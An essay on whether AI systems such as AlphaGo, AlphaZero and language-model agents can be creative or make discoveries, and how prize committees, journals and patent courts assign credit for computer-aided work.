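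Machines can pose questions. *Implications of Automating Science* (Kureha, 2023) mentions AM, a 1970s program that produced Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. People had known the conjecture since the 18th century, so AM only rediscovered it. Programs can generate conjectures endlessly, but the ability to tell which ones deserve 167 years of work is scarce. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems also helped produce a candidate framework for quantising gravity in November. That is closer to what Hassabis means by invention than any proof is, though human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

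### Halina: imagination without general understanding

Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems the way a clever animal does. Psychologists study this kind of problem solving with puzzles that require using a familiar object in a new way. In a classic experiment, people get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the lit candle to a wall. Few think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they see it as a container. Ravens have faced a similar puzzle, in which food hangs on a long string. After a few pecks, one bird pulled up a length of string, stood on it, and repeated this until it reached the food.

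Halina draws two requirements for insight from this research. The animal has to run through possible actions in its head before acting. It also has to understand general properties, such as the rigidity of a box, that apply beyond the situation where it learned them.

Halina thinks AlphaGo meets the requirement of mental simulation. Its search can try a move and drop it without playing it, and can consider moves that its training did not recommend. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls animals that test their ideas internally "Popperian creatures", after Karl Popper, and Halina thinks the search fits his description.

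According to 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, thinks people are wrong to remember move 37 as machine intuition, because the search chose it even though the network that imitated human players ranked other moves higher.

Graepel concludes that language models lack what made move 37 possible. When they write out intermediate steps, they are still predicting the next word, and they keep no separate record of which hypotheses they have confirmed or ruled out. The computer scientist David Duvenaud replied that the same complaints apply to people. Graepel answered that people do reason badly unaided, but much better with pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud said that similar tools should then be enough for language models. The Riemann proof, which came from a person, a language model and a proof checker, supports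 Duvenaud's view where a checker exists. It doesn't resolve Graepel's other question, whether the models are reliable where nobody can verify the answer.

Halina thinks the comparison with animals fails on general understanding. AlphaGo's knowledge covers only standard Go on a 19 × 19 board. Her own field shows that an impressive performance can mislead. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and lifted a bucket of food with it, which looked like a clear case of insight. Researchers later learned that wild crows of this species also make hooked tools, which weakened that interpretation. They had to look at many other situations to find this out. The ring attacks on KataGo tested a Go program in the same way. KataGo had seemed to understand which groups survive, but it misjudged an unusual group that the attacks created.

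Halina still sees AlphaGo as creative in its own way. People learn Go through proverbs and set sequences, which help them but can also make them overlook moves, much as people in the candle problem see the tack box only as a container. She quotes the professional Kim Sung Yong, who compared human players to artists who must finish the landscape they started, while AlphaGo can switch to a portrait. The comparison is a little generous, because self-play builds habits too. Separate training runs of AlphaZero settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, and KataGo's blind spot lasted for years.

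Halina and Hassabis agree on what AlphaGo did but classify it differently. Hassabis calls move 37 extrapolation because it obeyed the rules of Go, while Halina counts the players' conventions as part of the game and so sees the move as transforming the game.

### What AlphaZero is general at

Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, answer Halina's complaint about AlphaGo by saying that domain-generality is "precisely what subsequent systems like AlphaZero excel at". Their reply confuses the training algorithm, which is general, with the network it produces, which plays only one game.

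One could defend the remark by crediting the whole training process instead of the finished network. The process can learn many games, so in that sense it is general. But Halina requires that knowledge carry over from one situation to another, and AlphaZero's training carries nothing from one game to the next, as she had already pointed out in the article that Duede and Friedman cite. Copying networks between games in Ludii comes closer to meeting her requirement.

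Halina also uses "domain-general" differently from Duede and Friedman. Halina means knowledge that holds anywhere, such as the fact that a box is rigid. Duede and Friedman mean broad knowledge relevant to one field, and their example is fossil hunters who knew enough evolutionary biology, geology and anatomy to work out where to dig. AlphaZero's chess network arguably has that kind of breadth, because it copes with openings, attacks and endings of every sort, but it has no domain-general knowledge in Halina's sense.

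Duede and Friedman's other example, large language models, is a better one. The same network can write a proof, plan a chemical synthesis and explain a chess opening. Good scores in many subjects don't show whether it uses what it learned in one to do better in another, because the training text covers each of them. The slip about AlphaZero doesn't undermine their main argument, since they hold that a discoverer doesn't need domain-general knowledge.

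### Choosing among legal moves

Some critics accept AlphaZero's strength but deny that picking legal moves can ever be creative. The idea goes back to Ada Lovelace's comment on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 19th century. Kureha gives the usual reading, that machines do only what people program them to do, so any creativity belongs to the programmer. In 1950 Alan Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

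The fact that AlphaZero chooses from a finite set of legal moves is a poor reason to deny that it is creative. A 100-character poem written with 26 letters and a space is also one of a finite number of possible texts, about 10¹⁴³, which is more than the roughly 10¹²³ possible games of chess. Mikhail Tal chose his sacrifices from a finite set of legal moves too, so anyone who calls him creative can't object to AlphaZero on this ground.

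In chess, unlike in poetry, the rules also fix what counts as success. This leads to a better version of the objection, which Kureha bases on autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals freely. He distinguishes autonomy from automaticity, which is merely working without outside control. AlphaZero is automatic in this sense, since it found its own openings, but it never decided to play chess and could not have come to prefer a beautiful draw to an ugly win. Kureha finds this objection reasonable for now, though he notes that nobody understands how people become autonomous either.

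Under the autonomy objection, creativity depends on more than the move and the thinking behind it. Suppose Tal and AlphaZero sacrifice the same knight in the same position for the same reasons. Both are trying to win under rules they did not write, but Tal chose to be a chess player and could have stopped. Some people will think this makes his sacrifice creative and AlphaZero's a simulation of creativity. Kureha accepts that such a simulation could perform just as well, so we could not distinguish the two by the results of their games.

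Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, objects on moral and social grounds. In the extract from his essay in Futurist Gerd's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), he argues that algorithms are not moral agents, and compares them with a monkey at a typewriter that accidentally types out *Othello*. The comparison fits AlphaZero poorly, because the monkey produces the play once, by accident, amid nonsense, and could not follow it with *Macbeth*, whereas AlphaZero keeps winning, and fresh training runs reach similar strength. Kelly's point about responsibility is stronger, since AlphaZero can't answer for its moves any more than the monkey can answer for what the play means.

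Kelly also holds that human creativity is socially embedded. As Slashdot's *A Philosopher Argues That an AI Can't Be an Artist* quotes him, the claim "is not absolute", because it depends on the norms people adopt. He adds that people have attributed genius even to lifeless totems, and may come to do the same with machines. Go professionals took up AlphaGo's ideas much as they would a strong player's. They tried the ideas out against each other, dropped or ignored some, and played measurably better moves afterwards, although AlphaGo could neither defend its ideas nor respond to criticism. The Korean Go association also gave AlphaGo its highest rank, partly for creative play, according to Halina, which by itself might look like reverence for a totem.

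In *Artificial achievements*, Kieval argues more directly that AlphaGo's victory over Lee was an achievement of the system itself. He applies the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account, in which an achievement is the result of a difficult process that somebody competently brings about. AlphaGo's competence at Go is easy to grant. Difficulty is harder to establish, because Bradford explains it in terms of effort, and it is unclear whether a program makes any. AlphaGo uses a lot of electricity, but using energy is not enough to count as effort.

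### Farmers, a pulsar and a packing rule

In a related debate about scientific discovery, Duede and Friedman describe Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini's argument that AI systems can't make discoveries. She holds that a discovery must express the finder's competence in the field, and that the finder must have some insight into that competence.

Two examples show the appeal of this view. In 1974 farmers digging a well in China hit pieces of the Terracotta Army, the life-sized clay soldiers buried to guard the first emperor's tomb. In 2004 palaeontologists found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, after searching the Canadian Arctic for years. Both finds were important, but only the palaeontologists seem to have made a scientific discovery, and their competence is a natural explanation for the difference.

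Duede and Friedman answer with the example of the first pulsar, a kind of star that sends out regular radio pulses. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a second-year doctoral student, noticed some odd "scruff" in the recordings from a new radio telescope. She could not explain it, and others helped work out what it was, but she plainly discovered the pulsar. They conclude that competence often accompanies discovery but isn't essential to it.

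This example is weaker than they suggest. Bell Burnell had helped build the telescope and spent a long time reading its charts, so she knew what its ordinary output looked like. Noticing that the scruff was different took skill, even if explaining it took more. Her case counts against requiring deep theoretical expertise, but it is compatible with a more modest requirement.

They themselves propose that a discoverer succeeds in revealing or closing a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, and the palaeontologists closed one. Their main AI example is a DeepMind system for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when nobody knows which item comes next. A common rule, best-fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that can still take it. If an item of size 60 goes into a bin with 63 units left, the remaining 3 units may never be filled. A language model wrote alternative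 rules, a program scored them, and the best went back to the model for improvement, about a million times. The resulting rule packs tightly but avoids leaving small, useless spaces, and nobody had considered it before.

AlphaTensor closed a gap in mathematical knowledge by finding a faster way to multiply matrices, and another AlphaZero-style program revealed a gap in KataGo's play by learning to beat it.

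The proposal has trouble ruling out tools as discoverers. Duede and Friedman say a calculator is no discoverer because people could in principle get its answers anyway. But people could also work out perfect play in chess in principle, so this test would disqualify AlphaZero too. They presumably mean that nobody already had a workable method. They also credit the packing rule to the AI because its human authors "could not have gotten there alone". But Galileo could not have found Jupiter's moons without a telescope, and nobody credits the telescope with the discovery. The difference seems to be that the AI system picked out the answer, while the telescope only made the moons visible. Picking out answers reliably is a kind of competence, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

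Whether a system is competent is largely a factual question, and there is now some evidence on it. Researchers can read human concepts in AlphaZero's network, and information about the squares of future moves influences Leela's choices. Both are signs of chess-specific skill. The systems' insight into their own competence is patchier. KataGo often stayed confident until just before it lost a ring of stones, but AlphaFold attaches a confidence estimate to each prediction, which is at least a modest version of what Bergamaschi Ganapini asks for.

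### Measuring surprise

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want computable definitions of qualities such as surprise and novelty that apply equally to people and machines. They describe two existing ways to measure surprise, and move 37 shows how the two measures differ.

Shannon's surprisal measures how unlikely an event was, as −log₂ p. For a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 it is 13.3 bits. A terrible move that people play equally rarely scores exactly the same. Bayesian surprise measures how much the event changes someone's beliefs. Suppose a professional thinks there is a 5% chance that fifth-line shoulder hits of this kind are good, and raises this to 60% after studying the game. The Bayesian surprise is

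0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.05) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.95) ≈ 1.65 bits.

A rare blunder does not change the 5%, so it scores 0. This measure is much closer to what people mean when they call move 37 original. The score also depends on whose beliefs one starts with. Go Seigen had favoured the sequence AlphaGo used to shut Black into the corner, so a student of his would have been less surprised by it than others.

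Krenn and Champion doubt that either measure captures what scientists feel when a result surprises them, which often includes a sense of beauty. Novelty is just as hard to define. Champion describes one kind as overcoming "utility blindness", which seems to fit the early 3-3 invasion very well, because players knew the move but had failed to see what it was good for.

Krenn's own work includes a case that is hard to classify under most of the definitions. His group used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space, and found more than a dozen designs that are, in theory, more sensitive than the ones people had devised. Physicists can check the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis the researchers still could not say why the designs work. They are new and valuable, and on Duede and Friedman's account they close a gap. They are not yet creative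 if an idea must become part of a community's thinking to count as creative. The teaching filter that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero's concepts would probably have rejected them.

### Which disagreements evidence can settle

One way to sort these disputes is to ask whether both sides would still disagree if they had a complete record of every game and every calculation inside the program. If so, they are disagreeing about what "original" means.

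| Dispute | Facts or word? | What could change someone's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Did people supply AlphaZero's chess ideas? | Facts | A look at its inputs, which contain no openings or piece values |
| Did move 37 extend Go or transform it? | Word | Deciding whether "Go" includes the players' conventions |
| Does AlphaZero have domain-general knowledge? | Both | Agreeing on a meaning, then testing one trained network on a second game |
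| Can AI form a new theory from little data? | Facts | A proposed theory that later observations confirm |
| Must a creator choose its own goals? | Word | No game result, but perhaps a view about what people deserve praise for |
| Must a discoverer be competent? | Mostly word | Agreement about cases such as Bell Burnell's |
| Is a particular system competent? | Facts | Tests on unusual cases and studies of its network |

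The dispute over the word matters because it reflects different concerns. People who tie creativity to autonomy are usually thinking about admiration and responsibility, which matter a good deal in deciding how to treat a machine's work. Others tie it to new and valuable results, usually because they want to know what the machine can do next. For that question, it matters less that AlphaZero didn't choose its goal than that it transferred nothing from chess to shogi.

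## Who is credited when a computer helps to make a discovery

Prize committees, journals and patent offices have to decide who gets credit for a discovery, even if people disagree about what "original" means. The Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work that depends on computers in 1998, 2013 and 2024, and each time the laureates were the people who had built the method.

### The chemistry prizes of 1998 and 2013

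By 1929 physicists had the equations that govern how electrons hold a molecule together, but they could not solve them for most molecules. A molecule's wave function describes all its electrons at once and depends on three coordinates per electron. A water molecule has ten electrons, so recording its wave function at ten points along each of the 30 coordinates would take 10³⁰ numbers.

In 1964 Walter Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space, is enough to determine a molecule's lowest energy. The density depends on only three coordinates, so storing it on a grid with ten points along each axis takes 1,000 numbers. The proof did not give the formula that links density to energy, and other researchers needed more than 20 years to find approximations good enough for chemistry.

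John Pople made such calculations practical. He cut the computing time for the slowest step by a factor of 10 to 100, tested his methods on large sets of molecules so that chemists knew how far to trust them, and built them into a program called GAUSSIAN, released in 1970.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1998) gave half of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Kohn for density-functional theory and half to Pople for "computational methods in quantum chemistry". According to the Academy's *Additional background material on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1998* (1998), many if not most chemists had ridiculed the field 30 years earlier. Now, the Academy wrote, "Chemistry is no longer a purely experimental science." Pople won his half for the program GAUSSIAN, which thousands of chemists were using by then. They published what they found with it under their own names.

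The 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Martin Karplus, Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel, who in the 1970s found a way to simulate reactions in very large molecules. Quantum calculations can follow a reaction but are too slow for a whole protein. Classical physics, which treats atoms as balls joined by springs, is fast but can't show bonds breaking. The three combined the two methods, using quantum physics for the few atoms that react and classical physics for the rest.

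The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2013) called the computer "just as important a tool for chemists as the test tube". Its secretary, quoted in *Karplus, Levitt, Warshel win Nobel chemistry prize for cyber experiments* (2013), said the Nobel chemistry prize was about "taking the chemical experiment to cyberspace". Levitt, who had done the work at 20, attributed it partly to being in the right place at the right time.

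Chemists who used such methods were pleased. In *Computational chemistry wins 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (Scientific American, 2013), Ashutosh Jogalekar thought the committee had honoured the field more than the three winners. He regretted the absence of Norman Allinger, who had done the most to develop the balls-and-springs approach. The field had gained respect slowly, and Karplus found it hard to publish calculations about biology because journals thought a result that matched experiment was already known and one that went beyond experiment might be wrong.

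### Two prizes for AI in 2024

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave half the chemistry prize to David Baker for designing proteins by computer, and the other half jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold.

Baker's best-known early result is a protein called Top7. His group drew a shape that no known protein had, and their program, Rosetta, worked out a chain of 93 amino acids that should fold into it. The researchers had bacteria make the protein and used X-rays to confirm its shape.

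AlphaFold is the harder case, because it learned how to predict structures and its makers could not have written the rules down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) still credits the two men with the predictions, stating that "With its help, they have been able to predict" the structures of nearly all known proteins. It credits Jumper with the creative step. The first AlphaFold had come to a dead end, and Jumper, a fairly new employee who had simulated proteins for years, had "creative ideas" about how to improve it. The same text treats DeepMind's work on Go as a means to better AI models.

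Jumper agreed that people had done a great deal. Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* reports that he told reporters the team had not simply "pressed the AI button", and that each structure in the public archive AlphaFold learned from took somebody years of work. David Jones of University College London, who worked on the first version of AlphaFold, saw no radical change in the underlying science. Other groups were already using the evolutionary clues that AlphaFold relies on, and he thought DeepMind's achievement was putting the parts together so well.

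Some chemists objected to the award. Ball (2024), in *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?*, reports a complaint that AlphaFold does not involve "thinking like a chemist", because it solves the problem with sheer computing power. Ball, a science writer, still calls AlphaFold a transformational tool. Yicai's *Chinese Scientists Are Divided on AI's Nobel Prize Haul* found a similar split in China, where some researchers said AI had yet to produce a groundbreaking theory. These critics questioned whether the work deserved a chemistry prize, which is separate from whether the program deserved a share of it.

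The physics prize had gone to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton a day earlier "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) credited Hinton with a method that can "autonomously find properties in data". The Academy called the method autonomous but still gave its inventor all the credit. Several physicists complained that the work was computer science, but others, such as Matt Strassler at Harvard, thought it belonged to several fields.

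| Prize | Laureates | What they built |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry 1998 | Kohn, Pople | A theory and a program for calculating how electrons behave in molecules |
| Chemistry 2013 | Karplus, Levitt, Warshel | Simulations that mix quantum and classical physics |
| Chemistry 2024 | Baker | Software for designing proteins |
| Chemistry 2024 | Hassabis, Jumper | AlphaFold |
| Physics 2024 | Hopfield, Hinton | Early neural networks that store and find patterns |

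Awards for the methods behind AlphaZero have also gone to people. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, and David Silver won the 2019 ACM Prize in Computing for his work on game-playing programs. In a rare exception, the Korean Go association gave its highest rank to AlphaGo itself.

### Why committees reward the builders

Alfred Nobel's will awards the chemistry prize to the person who made the most important "discovery or improvement", so a better method qualifies even if its inventor discovers nothing with it. The Nobel Foundation's rules limit each science prize to three people. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold had 34 authors, and two of them won the prize. Crystallographers had determined some 200,000 structures over several decades. The Academy called that work the foundation for the prize, but they received no share of the prize for it.

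A prize can therefore leave out people whose contribution nobody disputes. The best-known case is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who helped discover the first pulsar. The 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics went to her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and to the radio astronomer Martin Ryle.

*Who wins the science prize when AI makes the discovery?*, a newspaper column reposted by LexisNexis, asks what would have happened if Bell Burnell had been an AI. The columnist argues that any line between the discoverer and the background is a convention, and that it tends to favour people near the end of the process and those in wealthy institutions. An AI result also depends on the engineers who built the model, the people who wrote its training text and the poorly paid workers who labelled its data. Prize committees could reply that they reward whoever can explain a result and take responsibility for it, but the columnist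 regards that as a social role too.

The column has one bad example, because Andrew Wiles did not use a computer to verify his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The four-colour theorem would have been a better one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases that they had specified. Mathematicians argued about whether to accept the proof, but they credited it to Appel and Haken.

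In the pulsar case, a Nobel committee overlooked the student who spotted the signal, so we can't infer much about what a program did from a committee's silence about it.

### Authorship requires someone to answer for the work

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as a co-author since the 1980s, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Journals had little reason to object until the winter of 2022–23, when a few papers appeared with ChatGPT listed as an author. *Nature* and *Science* both ruled this out in January 2023. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position a few weeks later.

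The reasons are clearest in the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many journals outside medicine also follow. An author must meet four conditions:

- contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to its data,
- help to write it or revise it critically,
- approve the final version,
- agree to answer for all of it.

A language model might meet the first two, but it can't take responsibility for an error or sign a statement about conflicts of interest. The editors therefore say that chatbots should not be authors and ask people to disclose how they used them. *Science* at first banned AI-generated text, then began allowing it with disclosure in November 2023.

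Under these rules, a model that supplied every idea in a paper would still not be an author. In October 2025, a group led by James Zou at Stanford tried the opposite with Agents4Science, an online conference that required an AI system as first author and also used AI systems as reviewers. The conference was an experiment to see what the systems could do, and the main journals did not change their rules.

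### Patent law and the DABUS cases

From 2018, Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents that named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. One was for a food container with a surface shaped so that containers interlock, and the other was for a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention in an emergency. Thaler said he had no part in either idea.

| Place | Year | Result |
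|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2021 | The patent office granted a patent, but it does not examine whether an invention qualifies |
| Australia | 2021–22 | A judge accepted DABUS as an inventor, and an appeal court reversed the decision |
| European Patent Office | 2021 | Refused, because an inventor must have legal capacity |
| United States | 2022 | Refused, because the law calls an inventor an "individual" |
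| United Kingdom | 2023 | Refused by the Supreme Court, because an inventor must be a person |
| Germany | 2024 | Refused DABUS, but let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention |

The courts were interpreting the word "inventor" in their patent laws, and their answer did not depend on how DABUS worked. They generally took Thaler's account of it as given, so none of them decided whether DABUS really had the ideas. Some computer scientists doubt that it did.

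People can still patent inventions they make with AI. In guidance issued in February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office required at least one person to have contributed significantly to the invention, using a test that courts had developed for sharing credit among several people. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. It now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or a database, and asks, as it does for any invention, whether a person conceived it, meaning that they formed a definite and complete idea of it.

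Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model returns a structure the chemist had never considered. The chemist chose the goal and may make and test the molecule, but it is debatable who had the complete idea. If no person did, there may be no valid patent. Applicants therefore have a good reason to understate the model's contribution, while companies that sell AI models have an equally good reason to emphasize it.

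### The enzyme that two groups found

Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses for human scientists to test. It said the laboratory had made its first discovery, an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which about 950 agents had found in a 21-hour search of DNA databases.

CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses. Bacteria store pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences, and enzymes use the stored pieces to recognise and cut the same virus later. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), the agents found repeats around an enzyme biologists already knew, not a new sequence. Anthropic said nobody had described this arrangement before. Its function was still unknown in early October.

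Some biologists thought the announcement oversold this. One wrote, in a post that Eli Lilly's chief executive endorsed, that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. The history of CRISPR supports this. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan reported the repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for, and researchers took about 20 years to show that they were a defence. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna turned the system into a tool for cutting chosen DNA in 2012. Their 2020 chemistry prize was again for a method, and the people who first saw the repeats did not share it.

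Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had made the discovery first. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that his unpublished doctoral work had described the pattern. His group had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Rodríguez Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

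Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. If that is right, the group's work did not reach the agents by either route. The reply doesn't rule out Mestre's own suspicion, because a scientist who knows the field can steer a search towards a promising family of enzymes without having seen anyone's unpublished data.

Scientists usually give priority to whoever makes a result public first, and by that rule Anthropic has the stronger claim, even if Mestre knew about the pattern earlier. The order matters less for originality. If the agents found the pattern without help, they were creative in Boden's psychological sense, though they were not the first to see it. If someone pointed them to the right enzymes, much of the discovery belongs to that person. The instructions and search logs would be the best evidence of which happened,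 and the dates of the announcement and the doctoral work can't settle it.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) had predicted this kind of trouble 15 months earlier, after OpenAI's president said that top scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from its models. It argued that experts were unlikely to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

### Authors who give the credit away

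In the spanning-tree paper of November 2026, the human authors claimed very little credit. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest cable layout that joins a group of towns. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of possible links. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one in 1995 that relies on random choices. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran gave a method without random choices and proved it as fast as any such method could be, but nobody could work out how fast that was.

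Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled the question with a method that takes proportional time and makes no random choices. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

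I find this more convincing than a company's announcement because the authors gave away credit they could easily have kept. It is also fairly specific, but "minimal" still covers choosing the problem and recognising that the answer was right, and the reader has to trust the authors' account of how little else they did. Levent Alpöge's letter about the Riemann hypothesis was more specific, naming particular steps that Claude had suggested.

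The three researchers are listed as the paper's authors because they are responsible for its contents. The engineers who built GPT-6.2 Astra are not listed, although the pattern of Nobel awards would favour them. Credit for work done with GAUSSIAN was divided in the same way, as the program's users published the papers and Pople, who made it, won a Nobel Prize. But a chemist who used GAUSSIAN supplied the idea and the program did the arithmetic, whereas Khanna and his colleagues say that their idea came from the program, which would mean that neither its users nor its builders had it.

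Priority is also becoming hard to assign. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on the same Monday in October that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief that certain problems can't be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. Human scientists have often reached the same result independently, and the Nobel committee has shared prizes between them, as in 1981 with Kenichi Fukui and Roald Hoffmann. The models are harder to treat as independent because they learned from much of the same text. Two nearly simultaneous results may mean that the human literature had already brought the answer within reach.

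### What credit depends on

One way to test whether a form of credit is evidence of originality is to ask if the decision would have changed had the machine contributed less. In the DABUS cases it would not have, because the courts would have refused a machine inventor however brilliant its ideas were. Journal authorship also fails the test, because it depends on someone being answerable for the work. Nobel committees credit the people responsible for an important discovery or improvement, and a more creative program would probably bring its builders more credit.

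US patent law is a partial exception. If a court cancelled a patent because no person had conceived the invention, it would first have to examine what the people and the program each did. Its findings would be indirect evidence about the program, but the court would only need to decide whether a person had the idea, not whether the program's output was original.

Scientists still mostly describe AI as a tool. Two winners of the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine said in December that AI could be a new beginning for science if researchers use it as a tool and don't rely on it entirely, according to AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026). This is sensible advice about how to work, but it doesn't settle where an idea came from. Manyika, however, cites a 2023 *Nature* article that argued AI had gone from a tool at the edge of research to a basic mechanism of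 discovery, though he adds that some announced advances have been exaggerated or false.

Michael Levitt, one of the 2013 laureates, worries less than many about results that nobody can explain. He told People's Daily Online in November that biology "is working with black boxes all the time", and that what matters is testing predictions against reliable data and having others reproduce the findings. By that standard, a discovery is equally sound whether a person or a program made it.
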